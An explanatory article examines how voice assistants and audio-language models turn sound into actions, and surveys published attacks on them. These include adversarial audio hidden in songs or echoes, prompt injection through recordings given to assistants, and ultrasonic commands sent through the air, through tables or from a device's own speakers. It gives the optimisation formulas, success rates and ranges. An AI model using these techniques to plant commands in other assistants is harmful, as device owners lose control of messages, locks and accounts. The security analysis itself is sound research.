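# Can machine-learning systems in everyday devices be safely exposed to untrusted audio from the environment?

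## How does a device turn sound into action, and whose sound is it?

A voice assistant is software that takes in sound through a microphone, works out what someone is asking for, and does it. Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa are the best-known examples, and similar software now runs on phones, speakers, cars, earphones, watches and meeting software. The first assistants mostly set timers and played songs, but current ones send messages, book tables and operate smart locks. They do much of this in response to unverified sound, meaning sound whose source and intent the device cannot establish. A microphone measures air pressure, which does not identify who caused the sound.

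### From the microphone to the tool call

Suppose someone in a kitchen says to a phone on the counter, "Hey Siri, tell Sam I'm running late."

A microphone turns sound pressure into a voltage. *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how circuits then amplify the voltage, filter out the highest frequencies and convert the rest to numbers. An iPhone takes 16,000 samples a second, according to *Hey Siri*, Apple's article on the phone's always-on listening. A recording at that rate cannot hold frequencies above 8,000 hertz, so it loses part of what a young listener would hear. Information about direction is often lost too. Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, for developers building voice products on its Gemini models, specifies the same sampling rate, and its sample code reduces a recording to a single channel. A speaker with several microphones can estimate where a voice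 came from, but a model that receives one channel cannot. This stage also relies on the voltage corresponding to something people in the room could hear. It does for ordinary sound, but not for certain ultrasound, which a microphone's own electronics can turn into speech.

The next stage is detecting the wake word, the phrase that makes a device start treating sound as a request. Apple's account, written for iOS 17, describes a small detector that runs all the time on a low-power processor. A neural network scores each slice of sound against 23 categories. These are three stages of each of the seven speech sounds in the trigger phrases, plus silence and background. A second component adds up the scores over time. The phone discards audio that does not contain the phrase. Because the first detector tends to accept doubtful audio, a larger model checks its candidates. On a personal device,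 another model compares the voice with five phrases the owner recorded during set-up. A final check uses the whole utterance to judge whether the speaker was addressing Siri.

Most of these checks guard against accidents. Apple lists three ways the system can wake when it should not: the owner says something like "seriously", another person says "Hey Siri", or another person says something like "cereal". A stranger who wants the phone to respond belongs to the second case, where the voice comparison is the main safeguard. The final check relies partly on signs of confusion in the transcription and on wording that does not resemble a request, and a clear command from a loudspeaker would probably show neither.

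Amazon's Echo speakers detect the wake word on the device by matching its acoustic pattern, then send the recording to Amazon's servers, where a more powerful model checks it again. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* say that the name "Alex", or someone saying "Alexa" on the radio or television, can still activate a speaker. According to Amazon's *Enable Wake Word Verification*, a page for device makers, the server check catches false activations caused by "election" and by mentions of "Alexa" in Amazon's commercials.

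Assistants also rely less on the wake word than they used to. Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode for everyone who joins Alexa+, the current version of its assistant. This mode lets a user make a further request without repeating the wake word, and Amazon says that it can mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a request. Google offers developers "proactive audio", which, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API*, makes the model respond only to queries directed at the device. So a model now estimates who is being addressed, a job once done by a fixed phrase. Stray speech can also stop an action. When Google's system detects someone talking over a reply, it cancels the reply and discards any pending function calls.

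Once the phone is awake, a speech recogniser turns the speech into text. *Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes the classic sequence. Pre-processing removes frequencies outside human hearing and stretches that are too quiet. The recogniser then extracts acoustic features, an acoustic model predicts the most likely speech sounds, and a language model refines the result using grammar and common words. Many newer recognisers do all of this in one network. Either way, the output is a line of text, such as "tell Sam I'm running late", with no record of the voice, the tone or the television in the background. The recogniser outputs the most probable words, even if nobody said them. Apple reports that its own recognition models sometimes "hallucinate" the trigger phrase because their training data contain so much of it.

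A language model then reads the text and picks a tool call, a request to run an outside function such as sending an email or unlocking a door. One sentence can trigger more than one action. In Amazon's example, a user asks Alexa+ to book lunch and share the plan with a friend, and the assistant makes the reservation and then sends the text message. MacRumors reports that on iPhones running iOS 27, a "system orchestrator" can draw on an index of mail, calendar and messages and on a toolbox of app functions. By this point the text carries no record of where it came from, and the system assumes that the owner wants the request carried out. Ling and colleagues add that spoken requests typically give the user nothing to look at before the action runs. Software outside the model can still limit what it does. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* leaves permissions with the application when a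 separate backend does the reasoning.

### A transcript, or the sound itself

The kitchen request went through the older design, called a cascade, which transcribes speech and passes the text to a language model. An audio-language model takes sound directly as input, without a transcript. Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, is typical. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy lies in each of 128 frequency bands, measured over 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart. An encoder compresses this into one vector for roughly every 40 milliseconds of sound, and the language model processes those vectors alongside any text.

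Both designs are in use. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes cascades as still widely adopted, and OpenAI offers developers a cascade, a single speech model, and a hybrid in which a live model speaks while a separate backend reasons and calls tools. The cascade has a security advantage because a program can inspect the text before the system acts. A model that takes sound directly may not produce such text. Google provides a transcript of the input only if the developer turns that option on.

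The argument for the newer design runs the other way. A transcript of "unlock the door" is identical whether the owner said it or an actor did. *You Are the Trigger* points out that features such as speaker identity survive inside an audio-language model, so it could in principle tell the two apart. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, has a useful way to put this. Let A be the audio, T its transcript and Y whatever the system needs to predict. The "acoustic surplus" is

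ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

where I(A; Y) measures how much the audio reveals about Y, and I(T; Y) how much the transcript does. If Y is the topic of a news story, the surplus is close to zero. If Y is "the owner meant this as a request", much of the evidence lies in the surplus.

Models do not necessarily use the surplus. Billa compared speech models with cascades built on the same language model. Ultravox agreed with its cascade almost completely on news topics, and when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Billa could also read a transcript forming in Ultravox's internal states. Qwen2-Audio diverged more from its cascade but did no better. Loud background chatter hurt the speech models more than the cascades on two of the three tasks.

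Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, looked for the loss inside the models, using recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles. A simple classifier reading the models' internal layers could identify the style 82–85% of the time, against 14% by chance. Three of the models, when asked to describe the tone, were right only 20–54% of the time. Qwen2-Audio recognised about 1% of whispers. Qwen2.5-Omni, whose training also included producing speech, recognised 94%, so training can evidently change this. These are small open models, and neither paper tested whether a model can tell a live voice from a television. Still, it would be rash to assume that a model uses information about where a command came from just because it receives that information.

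### Who can reach the microphone

The people and things that can put sound in front of a household device include:

- the owner, who may be making a request, talking to someone else or reading aloud
- guests and other members of the household (Amazon warns that notes saved with Alexa+ may be accessible to anyone using the device)
- children, including other people's
- passers-by, through an open window or from the next seat on a train
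- radio and television broadcasts
- songs, videos, podcasts and advertisements that someone chooses to play, usually without knowing everything in them
- other devices, such as a laptop on a call or a second assistant, and the device's own loudspeaker, whose loud playback Sigtia, Clark and colleagues, in *Multi-Task Learning for Voice Trigger Detection*, name as a difficulty for smart speakers.

An attacker can use any of these. In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who takes over an FM radio channel and broadcasts a hidden navigation command to drivers using their phones for directions. Ling and colleagues assume the sound comes from a nearby loudspeaker or from ordinary media that the victim plays. The attacker doesn't need to be in the building in either case.

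Much of the research concerns adversarial audio, which is sound altered so that a model interprets it differently from a human listener. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while in a black-box attack the attacker can only supply inputs and observe outputs. An attack built on one model transfers if it also works on another, so attackers hope to develop attacks using an open model on their own computer and then use them against a closed product. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, tried six attack techniques on commercial voice systems and found white-box attacks ineffective against black-box products. This is important evidence, but it predates the present generation of assistants, and many developers of audio-language models now publish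 the weights of their models or of closely related ones.

### Sound in the room, and sound in a file

Sound can reach these systems through the air to a microphone, or as audio that a user gives an assistant to process, such as a voice message, a recorded lecture or the feed of an online meeting. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe several versions of the second route in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, which presents an attack known as AudioHijack. A user may upload a tampered clip. A participant in a meeting may add hostile sound through their own audio stream. An agent that fetches material from web pages or chat messages may pick up a recording that the agent's owner never sees.

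Attacks through sound in a room face different obstacles from attacks hidden in a file. Sound in a room has to trigger the wake word or arrive while the device is listening for a follow-up. It also loses energy on the way and picks up echoes from walls and furniture, which Wang and colleagues note often ruins adversarial audio. A file avoids these acoustic effects, and it needs no wake word of its own because the user activates the device by asking for a summary. But the person who tampered with the file does not know what the user will ask. Researchers say that an attack works over the air when it succeeds through a loudspeaker and a microphone, and a success rate measured on files is weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed in a room.

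Audio can also pass from one route to another. A caller's voice reaches the phone as a digital stream, but if someone puts the call on speaker, every other device within range can pick it up as sound in the room.

### Material or instruction

Chen and colleagues write in *Devil's Whisper* that "voice is an open channel", so a command could come from any source. An email has an account behind it, and a typed request usually comes from someone at the keyboard, but sound carries no sender label. Speaker verification tries to identify the sender by checking whether a voice belongs to an enrolled person, but this is a statistical comparison that can accept an impostor or reject the enrolled person.

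Identifying a sound's source would not settle how a device should respond, because the same waveform can be material to analyse or an instruction to obey. Chu and colleagues present this dual use as a convenience in Qwen2-Audio. They trained its audio-analysis and conversation modes together, and they use no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) to switch between them. The model itself identifies the "command segments" in the audio. In their example, a clip opens with the sound of typing, and then a voice asks, "What is this sound?" The correct response is that it is a keyboard.

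Suppose the user asks for a summary of a recorded interview, and the person in the recording asks a question or tells the listener to forward an email. Those words are part of the material to be summarized, but nothing in the waveform marks them as such, and a model trained to find commands in audio may well obey them. Planting instructions in material that a model is only meant to process is called prompt injection. A developer can at least put a typed request and an attached recording into separate fields, but when the request is spoken in a noisy room, the owner's words and everyone else's reach the model in one stream.

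### What would count as safe

No device of this kind will be free of mistakes. Qwen2-Audio had a word error rate of 1.6% even on clean recordings of people reading aloud, and Amazon accepts that its speakers sometimes wake for the television. A workable definition of "safe" is that, for each action sound alone can trigger, there is a limit on how often sound the owner did not intend sets it off, and a limit on the damage when that happens. By this definition, a speaker that plays the wrong song once a week is irritating but safe, while a front door that opens for a stranger even once a year is neither usable nor safe.

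The first limit is harder to keep against an attacker, who can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen and colleagues count an attack on a device as successful if the device obeys at least twice in no more than 30 plays. At a rate of two in 30, ten plays have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. An error rate that a household could tolerate when the errors are accidental may therefore be far too high when an attacker controls the loudspeaker, unless the harm from a single success is small.

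## How can an ordinary-sounding recording carry a command?

An attacker can play a smart speaker a recording of someone asking it to unlock a door, but everyone in the room will understand the request and the owner may cancel it. Adversarial audio hides the command in a recording that people take for noise, a song or a slightly echoing voice. Unlike ultrasonic commands, it stays within the range of human hearing and exploits differences in how people and speech recognisers turn sound into words.

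### Commands that sound like noise

An early demonstration came in 2016 from Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, in *Hidden Voice Commands*. They tried both a black-box and a white-box attack.

The black-box attacker starts with a computer-spoken command and reduces it to acoustic features, which summarise the strength of different frequencies in each slice of about 20 milliseconds. The attacker then turns the features back into sound. This process loses much of what helps people follow speech but keeps most of what the recogniser uses. The attacker searches by trial and error for a version that the recogniser still transcribes correctly but people do not.

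Google's recogniser, running on two phones, correctly transcribed a degraded "OK Google" in 38 of 40 trials and the clean recording in 36 of 40. Paid transcribers understood 22% of the degraded versions and 89% of the clean ones. Other commands worked less well: the phones recognised "turn on airplane mode" 75% of the time when it was clean and 45% when it was degraded. They recognised the degraded "call 911" 40% of the time, while people understood it 94% of the time. The researchers had believed that version was unintelligible, and they suggest that Americans may know the phrase so well that they recognise it anyway.

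For the white-box attack, the team built sounds from scratch for CMU Sphinx, an open-source speech recogniser of the time. They shortened each speech sound to about four slices of audio, where a human speaker might take a dozen. Sphinx recognised one such command in 82 of 100 plays. People made 377 attempts to write down the hidden commands, and the researchers judged that only one had the right meaning. When the team placed a command between two normal sentences, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it, so most evidently did not think it was speech.

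Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, showed that an attacker can create noise-like commands without knowing the particular model, by exploiting the signal processing that comes before it. Many recognisers record how strong each frequency is and discard its phase (where the wave is in its cycle). Two recordings with different phases can therefore produce nearly the same features, even if one is clear speech and the other sounds harsh and broken. Abdullah and colleagues generated over 20,000 unintelligible samples this way and succeeded against all 12 models they tried, seven of them proprietary. They argue that making the model more robust would not help much, since the features it receives are almost the same with or without an attack.

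All these commands are easy to notice. A person who hears a burst of static and then a confirmation from the speaker has good reason to be suspicious, so an attacker would rather hide the command in sound that people already expect to hear.

### Searching for a small change

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, treated this as an optimisation problem. They took a recording and looked for the smallest change that would make DeepSpeech, an open recogniser then maintained by Mozilla, output a phrase of their choice. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker solves

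minimise |d|² + c · ℓ(x + d, t), subject to D(d) ≤ τ

where

- x is the original recording, a list of 16,000 numbers for each second of sound
- d is the change, a list of the same length that the attacker adds to x
- t is the phrase the attacker wants the recogniser to output
- ℓ(x + d, t) is the loss, a number that shrinks as the recogniser assigns more probability to t
- |d|² is the total energy of the change, found by squaring its numbers and adding them up
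- c sets how much weight the search gives to the phrase rather than to keeping the energy low
- D(d) is the peak size of the change relative to the peak of the recording, in decibels, and τ is the limit on it.

DeepSpeech divides sound into 50 slices a second and gives a probability for each letter in each slice. People can say a phrase quickly or slowly, so many sequences of letters and pauses spell the same words. The probability of the target phrase t is the sum of the probabilities of all those sequences, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that sum. The attacker begins with a loose limit τ on the size of the change, finds a change that works, then repeats the search with tighter limits until it fails.

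Finding the right changes to a recording by trial and error would be hopeless. A ten-second clip contains 160,000 numbers, and testing a small change to each one separately would take 160,000 runs of the recogniser for a single step. The gradient provides the same information with far less computation. It lists how much, and in which direction, the loss would move if each number changed slightly. Because a neural network is a chain of simple functions, a computer can work backwards through the chain and obtain the whole list in one pass, using a small multiple of the computation needed to run the model once. Developers already use this method to adjust the model's weights during training, and an attacker can use it to adjust the recording instead while keeping the weights fixed.

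Carlini and Wagner found that one large step along the gradient was not enough to produce a chosen phrase, so their method takes thousands of small ones. They tried to get each of 100 speech clips transcribed as ten different wrong phrases, and succeeded every time. The peak of the change to the recording was on average 31 decibels below the peak of the recording itself, or about 1/35 of its height. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Each file took about an hour to make on one graphics card of the period, or a few minutes each when they made ten at once.

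The recording did not have to contain speech. The attack also worked on five-second clips of classical music, though it needed a somewhat larger change of about −20 decibels. Making the recogniser miss speech altogether took a smaller change than making it output a particular phrase. A short clip can hold a long command, since Carlini and Wagner reached DeepSpeech's maximum of 50 characters a second, far faster than anyone talks.

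For these results, the attackers fed files directly into a recogniser whose weights they had. A little random noise was enough to break the smallest changes. Making a file survive such noise required a change about 10 decibels larger, and making it survive MP3 compression required one about 15 decibels larger. None of the files worked when played through a loudspeaker.

### How large is the change?

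The usual measure in this research is the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares average power instead of peaks:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(Pₓ / P_d)

Here Pₓ is the power of the original recording and P_d is the power of the change. The "noise" is whatever the attacker added, even if it does not sound noisy. If an attack has a ratio of 28.6 decibels, the recording has 10^2.86, or about 724, times the power of the change. Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten, so at 20 decibels the change has 1/100 of the recording's power, and at 0 the two are equally powerful.

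A high ratio does not guarantee that a change is hard to hear. A faint hiss may be obvious in the gap between two words but inaudible under a drum roll. A change can also have a low ratio and attract little attention. Adding a natural echo, for example, lowers the ratio sharply because it alters almost every number in the recording, but people hear echoes all day and rarely remark on them. The listening tests therefore measure stealth better than the ratio does.

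### Hiding the change

The simplest approach, used in the formula above, limits the size of the change. It came from research on images, where a tiny change to every pixel is hard to see. It works less well for sound because it treats all frequencies and moments alike.

A command can be hidden through masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds near it in frequency inaudible. For example, a 60-decibel tone at 1,000 hertz raises the level that neighbouring tones must reach to be heard. MP3 encoders calculate these thresholds to discard detail that listeners wouldn't miss. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) used the same calculation to find where they could add sound. At each step of the search, they scaled down the gradient wherever the change was close to being audible, so most of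 the change ended up beneath louder parts of the recording. They also aligned the target phrase with the parts of the recording that suited it best.

The researchers attacked Kaldi, a widely used open toolkit, with a model trained on more than 80 hours of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. They suspected from parts of the Amazon Echo's firmware that it used Kaldi too, but they did not attack an Echo. When the search ignored whether people could hear the added noise, 500 steps brought the word error rate, measured against the attacker's phrase, down to 1.4%, but the noise was clearly audible. Masking and alignment cut the noise by about half on their decibel measure of audible excess, but the error rate rose to 36%. Even this setting let the noise exceed the hearing thresholds by up to 20 decibels, so "hidden below the threshold" overstates how well it was concealed. Longer searches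 recovered much of the lost success. In sets of 100 attempts with up to 5,000 steps each, between 2 and 9 attempts failed, depending on the type of sound and how strictly the researchers applied the thresholds.

Schönherr and colleagues then tested people with headphones in a soundproofed room. Twenty-two listeners transcribed the original speech with an error rate of 12.59% and the altered speech with one of 12.61%, and nobody made out the hidden text. In a second test, 27 listeners compared the altered clips with the originals and usually rated the originals higher. So people could often hear a difference, but they could not make out a command. That may be enough for an attacker, since someone listening to the radio has no clean copy for comparison.

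Music hides a command better than speech does, because speech is full of quiet gaps. In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands such as "Echo, open the front door" in pop, rock, rap and soft music. Their target was also Kaldi, running a different model. They first ran a spoken version of the command through the model and noted which sequence of speech-sound labels led to the right text. Then they altered the song by gradient descent until the model assigned it the same labels, while limiting the size of the change. They report that people typically need six or more slices of audio to make out a speech sound, while recognisers need only three or four, so they could shorten the command and alter less of the song.

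Researchers made more than 200 altered songs from 26 originals and 12 commands. When the speech recognizer Kaldi received the songs as files, it transcribed every word of every command. The signal-to-noise ratios ranged from 14 to 18.6 decibels, so the changes had about 1.4% to 4% of the song's power. Versions designed to work when played through a loudspeaker needed much larger changes, with ratios below 2 decibels.

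Of 204 people recruited online, 15% noticed something abnormal in the soft songs (the files, not the loudspeaker versions) and 23–28% in the other genres. None recognised a word of any command. These results favour the attacker, but both 2018 studies are outdated as a guide to current products, because they required full access to a model of a design that many newer recognisers have abandoned.

The fourth approach lets the change be audible but makes it sound natural. In a room, sound reaches the ear both directly and as delayed copies reflected from the walls and furniture. Convolution can imitate this by adding up shifted and scaled copies of a recording. *AdvReverb* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023) started from the echo pattern of a real room and adjusted it separately for each short stretch of sound until the recogniser output the attacker's phrase. It penalised patterns that strayed too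 far from the real one. *SMACK* applies a related idea to speech, changing features such as prosody (the rhythm and melody of a voice) instead of adding noise.

*AdvReverb* is especially useful because it compares the approaches on the same systems. Thirty volunteers rated how likely each clip was to have been altered. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where listeners miss altered clips as often as they wrongly flag clean ones. Guessing would give 0.5.

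| How the attacker limited the change | Listeners' equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Limit on peak size | 0.07 |
| Penalty on total energy | 0.06 |
| Masking | 0.28 |
| Masking, adapted to survive a filter that removes inaudible sound | 0.07 |
| Imitated echo | 0.33 |

Listeners caught the first two kinds easily. Masking did well until the defender applied a filter that removes whatever people cannot hear. Chen and colleagues could get the masking attack past this filter only by making it audible again. If a device discards the inaudible part of a sound, a command has to be audible, and the attacker depends on people hearing it and not caring. The echo was the best disguise of the five, though listeners still did better than chance.

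### When the attacker cannot see inside

Computing gradients requires a model's weights, which companies do not publish for their commercial recognisers. One alternative is transfer, in which a recording made for one recogniser is used on another, but this was unreliable in the early work. When Yuan and colleagues gave songs made for Kaldi to DeepSpeech, it decoded none of them correctly. A file-transcription service from the Chinese company iFLYTEK recognised "open the door" and "good night" every time, but got only 66% on "airplane mode on".

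An attacker is more likely to succeed after training a local imitation of the target. *Devil's Whisper* did this, using about 1,500 queries and five hours of training, according to *KENKU* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023). *KENKU*'s own method needs no imitation. Like the noise-like commands, it relies on the fact that recognisers depend on similar acoustic features. It alters a song until its features resemble those of the spoken command. The attacker can calculate both sets of features on an ordinary computer, and needs only text output from the target to tune the balance between success and stealth. Wu and colleagues reported a 100% success rate on files sent to recognisers from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFLYTEK.

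These attacks were less stealthy, however, because attackers lacked gradients from the actual target and compensated with larger changes to the audio. *Hearing Without Noticing?* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that 46% of participants in the *KENKU* study could identify the hidden commands. In the study of NI-Occam, another black-box attack, only about 11% of participants thought the audio sounded normal.

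In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Xu and colleagues accept that the change will be audible and try to make it easy to ignore. Their method first searches for a piece of music whose masking thresholds best cover the command's frequencies. It then optimises the change to match the command's acoustic features while avoiding the sharp, irregular peaks that draw attention. Smooth noise tends to fade into the background of a dense electronic track, though even a small disturbance stands out in a sparse piano piece.

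The attack succeeded every time against five commercial recognition services and, through a loudspeaker, against the assistants Gemini, Alexa and Doubao. Against the same assistants, *KENKU* also scored 100% and NI-Occam scored 77.78%. NI-Occam's rate matches seven successes in nine, so the comparison may rest on few trials, and I would not assume that the 100% rates hold for every command and every room.

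The improvement in stealth is clearer. The abstract of *Hearing Without Noticing?* reports a study of 200 participants in which 55.6% took the loudspeaker version for harmless audio, over 20% better than earlier methods. About 10% detected speech in it, compared with more than 43% for the baseline. Nearly half the listeners were still suspicious, but a researcher had asked them to pay attention, and few people listen that closely to music in a shop.

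Researchers have not settled which music hides a command best. Yuan and colleagues received the fewest complaints about soft music, which seems to contradict the advice to choose dense tracks. But the two studies used different songs and attacks, and a change that is hard to hear in one song may be obvious in another, which is presumably why matching the music to the command helps.

### Why people and recognisers disagree

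Recognisers and people can interpret the same recording differently, partly because recognisers are designed to ignore the pitch of a voice, the echo of a room and other details that do not affect the words. An attacker can freely alter any detail the recogniser ignores, and people may rely on that detail to tell speech from static. A recogniser can also accept a speech sound that is too short for a person to register.

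Attention and expectation also shape what people hear. They can follow one voice at a party and ignore the rest, and they hear a bit of crackle in a song as part of the recording. A recogniser calculates the most probable words for the whole mixture of sounds, so an attacker only has to make the hidden command more probable than the alternatives, whether or not someone in the room would hear those words.

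Speech recognisers are fundamentally vulnerable because training shows them only a tiny part of the audio they might receive. Schönherr and colleagues attribute the weakness to the enormous number of parameters in a neural network, which leave "blind spots" where a small change in the input produces a very different output. Ordinary noise rarely hits one of these spots, but an attacker can use gradient descent to find them, so a recogniser can work well in a noisy kitchen and still fail against a deliberate attack.

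Newer recognisers are much more accurate, but this disguise can still work on them. Wav2Vec2 is a fair test because it learns its own features from the waveform instead of relying on the fixed ones that the noise-like commands exploited. The version in *AdvReverb* had a word error rate of 1.9% on recordings of people reading aloud, yet Chen and colleagues made it output their phrase in 95% of attempts. Audio-language models are also vulnerable. AudioHijack, Chen and colleagues' attack on recordings that users give to an assistant, uses the same imitated echo and worked on all 13 recent models they tested.

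Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* that attacks which add noise to the waveform often transfer poorly to black-box recognisers, and they propose altering speech features instead. Protopopov (2026) notes in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* that people can typically hear the attacks that still work when played through a loudspeaker in a room. To make them less noticeable, Protopopov uses much the same search as in 2018, but adds a penalty for sounds that a model of human hearing predicts people will notice.

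## How can a microphone pick up a command that no one can hear?

When an attacker hides a command in a song or an imitated echo, anyone in the room can still hear the song or echo. This is also true of AudioHijack, although press reports often call it "inaudible". Ultrasonic attacks use sound that is too high to hear, and a flaw in the microphone's electronics turns it into speech in the recording. The speech recogniser then correctly transcribes a command that was never audible in the room.

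### A tone that appears inside the microphone

In an ideal microphone, doubling the sound pressure would exactly double the voltage. Real microphones, and the amplifiers behind them, stray slightly from this rule. Ling and colleagues write the output as

output = k₁s + k₂s² + k₃s³ + …

where s is the incoming sound, k₁ is the normal gain, and k₂ and k₃ are small. With ordinary speech, the extra terms add a little distortion that nobody minds. But squaring a wave creates frequencies that the wave did not contain, and some of them can be far lower than the originals.

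Suppose an attacker wants a phone to record a tone of 1 kilohertz (1,000 cycles a second), which anyone could hear, without playing one. The attacker plays a 25-kilohertz tone, called the carrier, and makes its strength rise and fall 1,000 times a second. If t is the time in seconds, a = 2π × 1,000 × t and b = 2π × 25,000 × t, the sound is

s = (1 + m cos a) cos b

where m, between 0 and 1, sets how far the strength swings. Multiplied out, this is three tones, at 24, 25 and 26 kilohertz. Human hearing stops at about 20 kilohertz, so the room seems silent.

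The microphone's squared term changes that. Because cos² b = ½(1 + cos 2b),

s² = ½(1 + m cos a)² + ½(1 + m cos a)² cos 2b

The second part contains only frequencies around 50 kilohertz. The first part expands to

½ + m cos a + ½m² cos² a

and its middle term, m cos a, is a tone at 1 kilohertz. The last term adds a fainter tone at 2 kilohertz, at most a quarter as strong, and the rest is a constant voltage that the circuit blocks.

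Phones have a filter that removes ultrasound, but it comes after the microphone and amplifier. By then the 1-kilohertz voltage already exists, and the filter lets it through like any other audible tone.

The same algebra works for a whole sentence. If v is the waveform of the spoken command, the squared term leaves v + ½v², which is the command plus some distortion. To check how much the distortion matters, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, sent the word "Hey" to a phone by ultrasound and through a normal loudspeaker. On a standard measure of how far a recording differs from the original voice, the ultrasonic version scored 7.6 and the loudspeaker version 3.1. Recognisers typically accept anything below 8.

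Squaring also makes these attacks fade quickly with distance. In open air, sound pressure falls by about half each time the distance doubles. The voltage from an ordinary voice halves too, but the voltage from an ultrasonic command falls to a quarter because it depends on the square of the pressure. Air also absorbs ultrasound, which weakens the command further.

### From the laboratory bench to the table top

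Zhang and colleagues tried their attack on 16 kinds of device running seven recognition systems, and it worked on nearly all of them. They started a FaceTime call on an iPhone, switched a phone to airplane mode and changed the destination in an Audi's navigation system. They mainly used a laboratory signal generator and an ultrasonic loudspeaker, which produced 125 decibels at 10 centimetres.

The greatest distance at which a device recognised the command was 1.75 metres for an iPhone 4s and 1.65 metres for an Amazon Echo, but only 18 centimetres for an iPhone 7 Plus and 4 centimetres for an iPhone 6s. All the iPhones ran Siri, so the researchers attributed most of the difference to the microphones and circuits. A portable version built around a phone reached only 27 centimetres, even with an added amplifier. Background noise also mattered. An Apple Watch responded to "turn on airplane mode"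 every time in office noise but only 30% of the time in street noise. Also in 2017, Song and Mittal's *Inaudible Voice Commands* reported a 100% success rate against an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% against an Echo at 2 metres.

More power helps only up to a point. Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues explain in *Light Commands* (2020) that the attacker's loudspeaker has the same kind of distortion as the microphone, so at high enough power it produces the command as audible speech. An earlier team reduced this problem by splitting the signal among 61 loudspeakers, but audible leakage still limited their range to about 7.6 metres in open space.

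In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) sent the ultrasound through a table instead of the air, using a $5 vibrating disc fixed to the underside to reach a phone lying on top. This worked on 15 of 17 phone models. To rule out sound leaking through the air, they plugged a phone's microphone opening with cotton and tape. An airborne attack then failed, but the attack through the table still worked. The two phones that resisted both had curved backs. Installing the same operating system on one of them and on a vulnerable phone did not change the results, so the phone's body was a likelier explanation than its software.

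The command's range depended on the table's material. It travelled 9.1 metres along a strip of aluminium, the longest piece the team could buy, but no more than 50 centimetres through fibreboard, and it failed on plastic. Because most of the energy stayed in the table, background noise interfered less than it did with DolphinAttack. A phone 30 centimetres away still carried out the command "read my message" 80% of the time in restaurant-level noise. According to SciTechDaily, Ning Zhang, one of the researchers, suggests putting the phone on a tablecloth as a defence.

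People nearby can still notice an inaudible command if the phone answers aloud, so Yan and colleagues first told the phone to turn its volume down. In a quiet room, its replies then faded into the background noise beyond about 50 centimetres, but a microphone hidden under the table could still record them. The team used this method to have a phone read out a text message containing a login code. Five volunteers from the laboratory noticed nothing as long as they did not look at their screens.

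### Loudspeakers the victim already owns

All these attacks need someone to bring special equipment close to the device. Xia, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)*, instead used the loudspeakers in phones, laptops, televisions and cars. An attacker could put the signal in a video, a web page or an app without going near the victim.

Ordinary digital audio stops at about 22 kilohertz, which leaves little room above the range that most adults hear. DolphinAttack's signal is too wide to fit in that room because it carries the speech twice, once on each side of the carrier, like the tones at 24 and 26 kilohertz in the example. One copy is enough, because squaring the sum of two tones produces a tone at the difference between their frequencies, so 25 and 26 kilohertz can make 1 kilohertz. Xia and colleagues kept the carrier and only one copy, and placed them between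 16 and 22 kilohertz.

In one version of the attack, a device's own loudspeaker plays the command to its microphone. The command has to be short, because an assistant mutes its loudspeaker or turns it down once it detects the wake word. The shortest delay before this happened, measured across four assistants, was 0.77 seconds, which is long enough for a speeded-up "open the door". On the iPhone X, XR and 8, the researchers could also silence Siri's reply, because its volume is separate from that of music and video. Several other devices carried out the command but answered aloud.

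In the other version, one device attacks another nearby. The table gives the greatest distance, in centimetres, at which at least 80% of attempts succeeded.

| Loudspeaker | iPhone XR | Galaxy S9 | LG ThinQ V35 | Echo Dot (1st generation) | Google Home 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone XR | 3 | 6 | 50 | 6 | 7 |
| MacBook Pro | 9 | 25 | 130 | 30 | 25 |
| Ford Fusion (car audio) | 30 | 82 | 320 | 210 | 230 |
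| Samsung television | 35 | 80 | 460 | 350 | 320 |

A television could therefore reach a smart speaker across a small living room, while a phone had to be almost touching its target. Xia and colleagues suggest that Siri was harder to attack because it compares the wake word with the owner's voice and rejects distorted versions. That cannot fully explain the difference, because Google's assistant on phones makes a similar check, yet the LG phone was the easiest of the five devices to attack.

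The attack also worked badly when the signal overlapped with a soundtrack, so the attacker has to find a silent stretch. MP3 compression, which discards most sound above 16 kilohertz, stopped every attack on Siri, but not those on Google Assistant, Alexa or Cortana. With café noise and 25 centimetres between the devices, the command got through only 40% of the time.

Xia and colleagues concede that some young people may hear their signal, which starts at 16 kilohertz. Zhang and colleagues had stayed above 20 kilohertz because children can hear sounds just below that.

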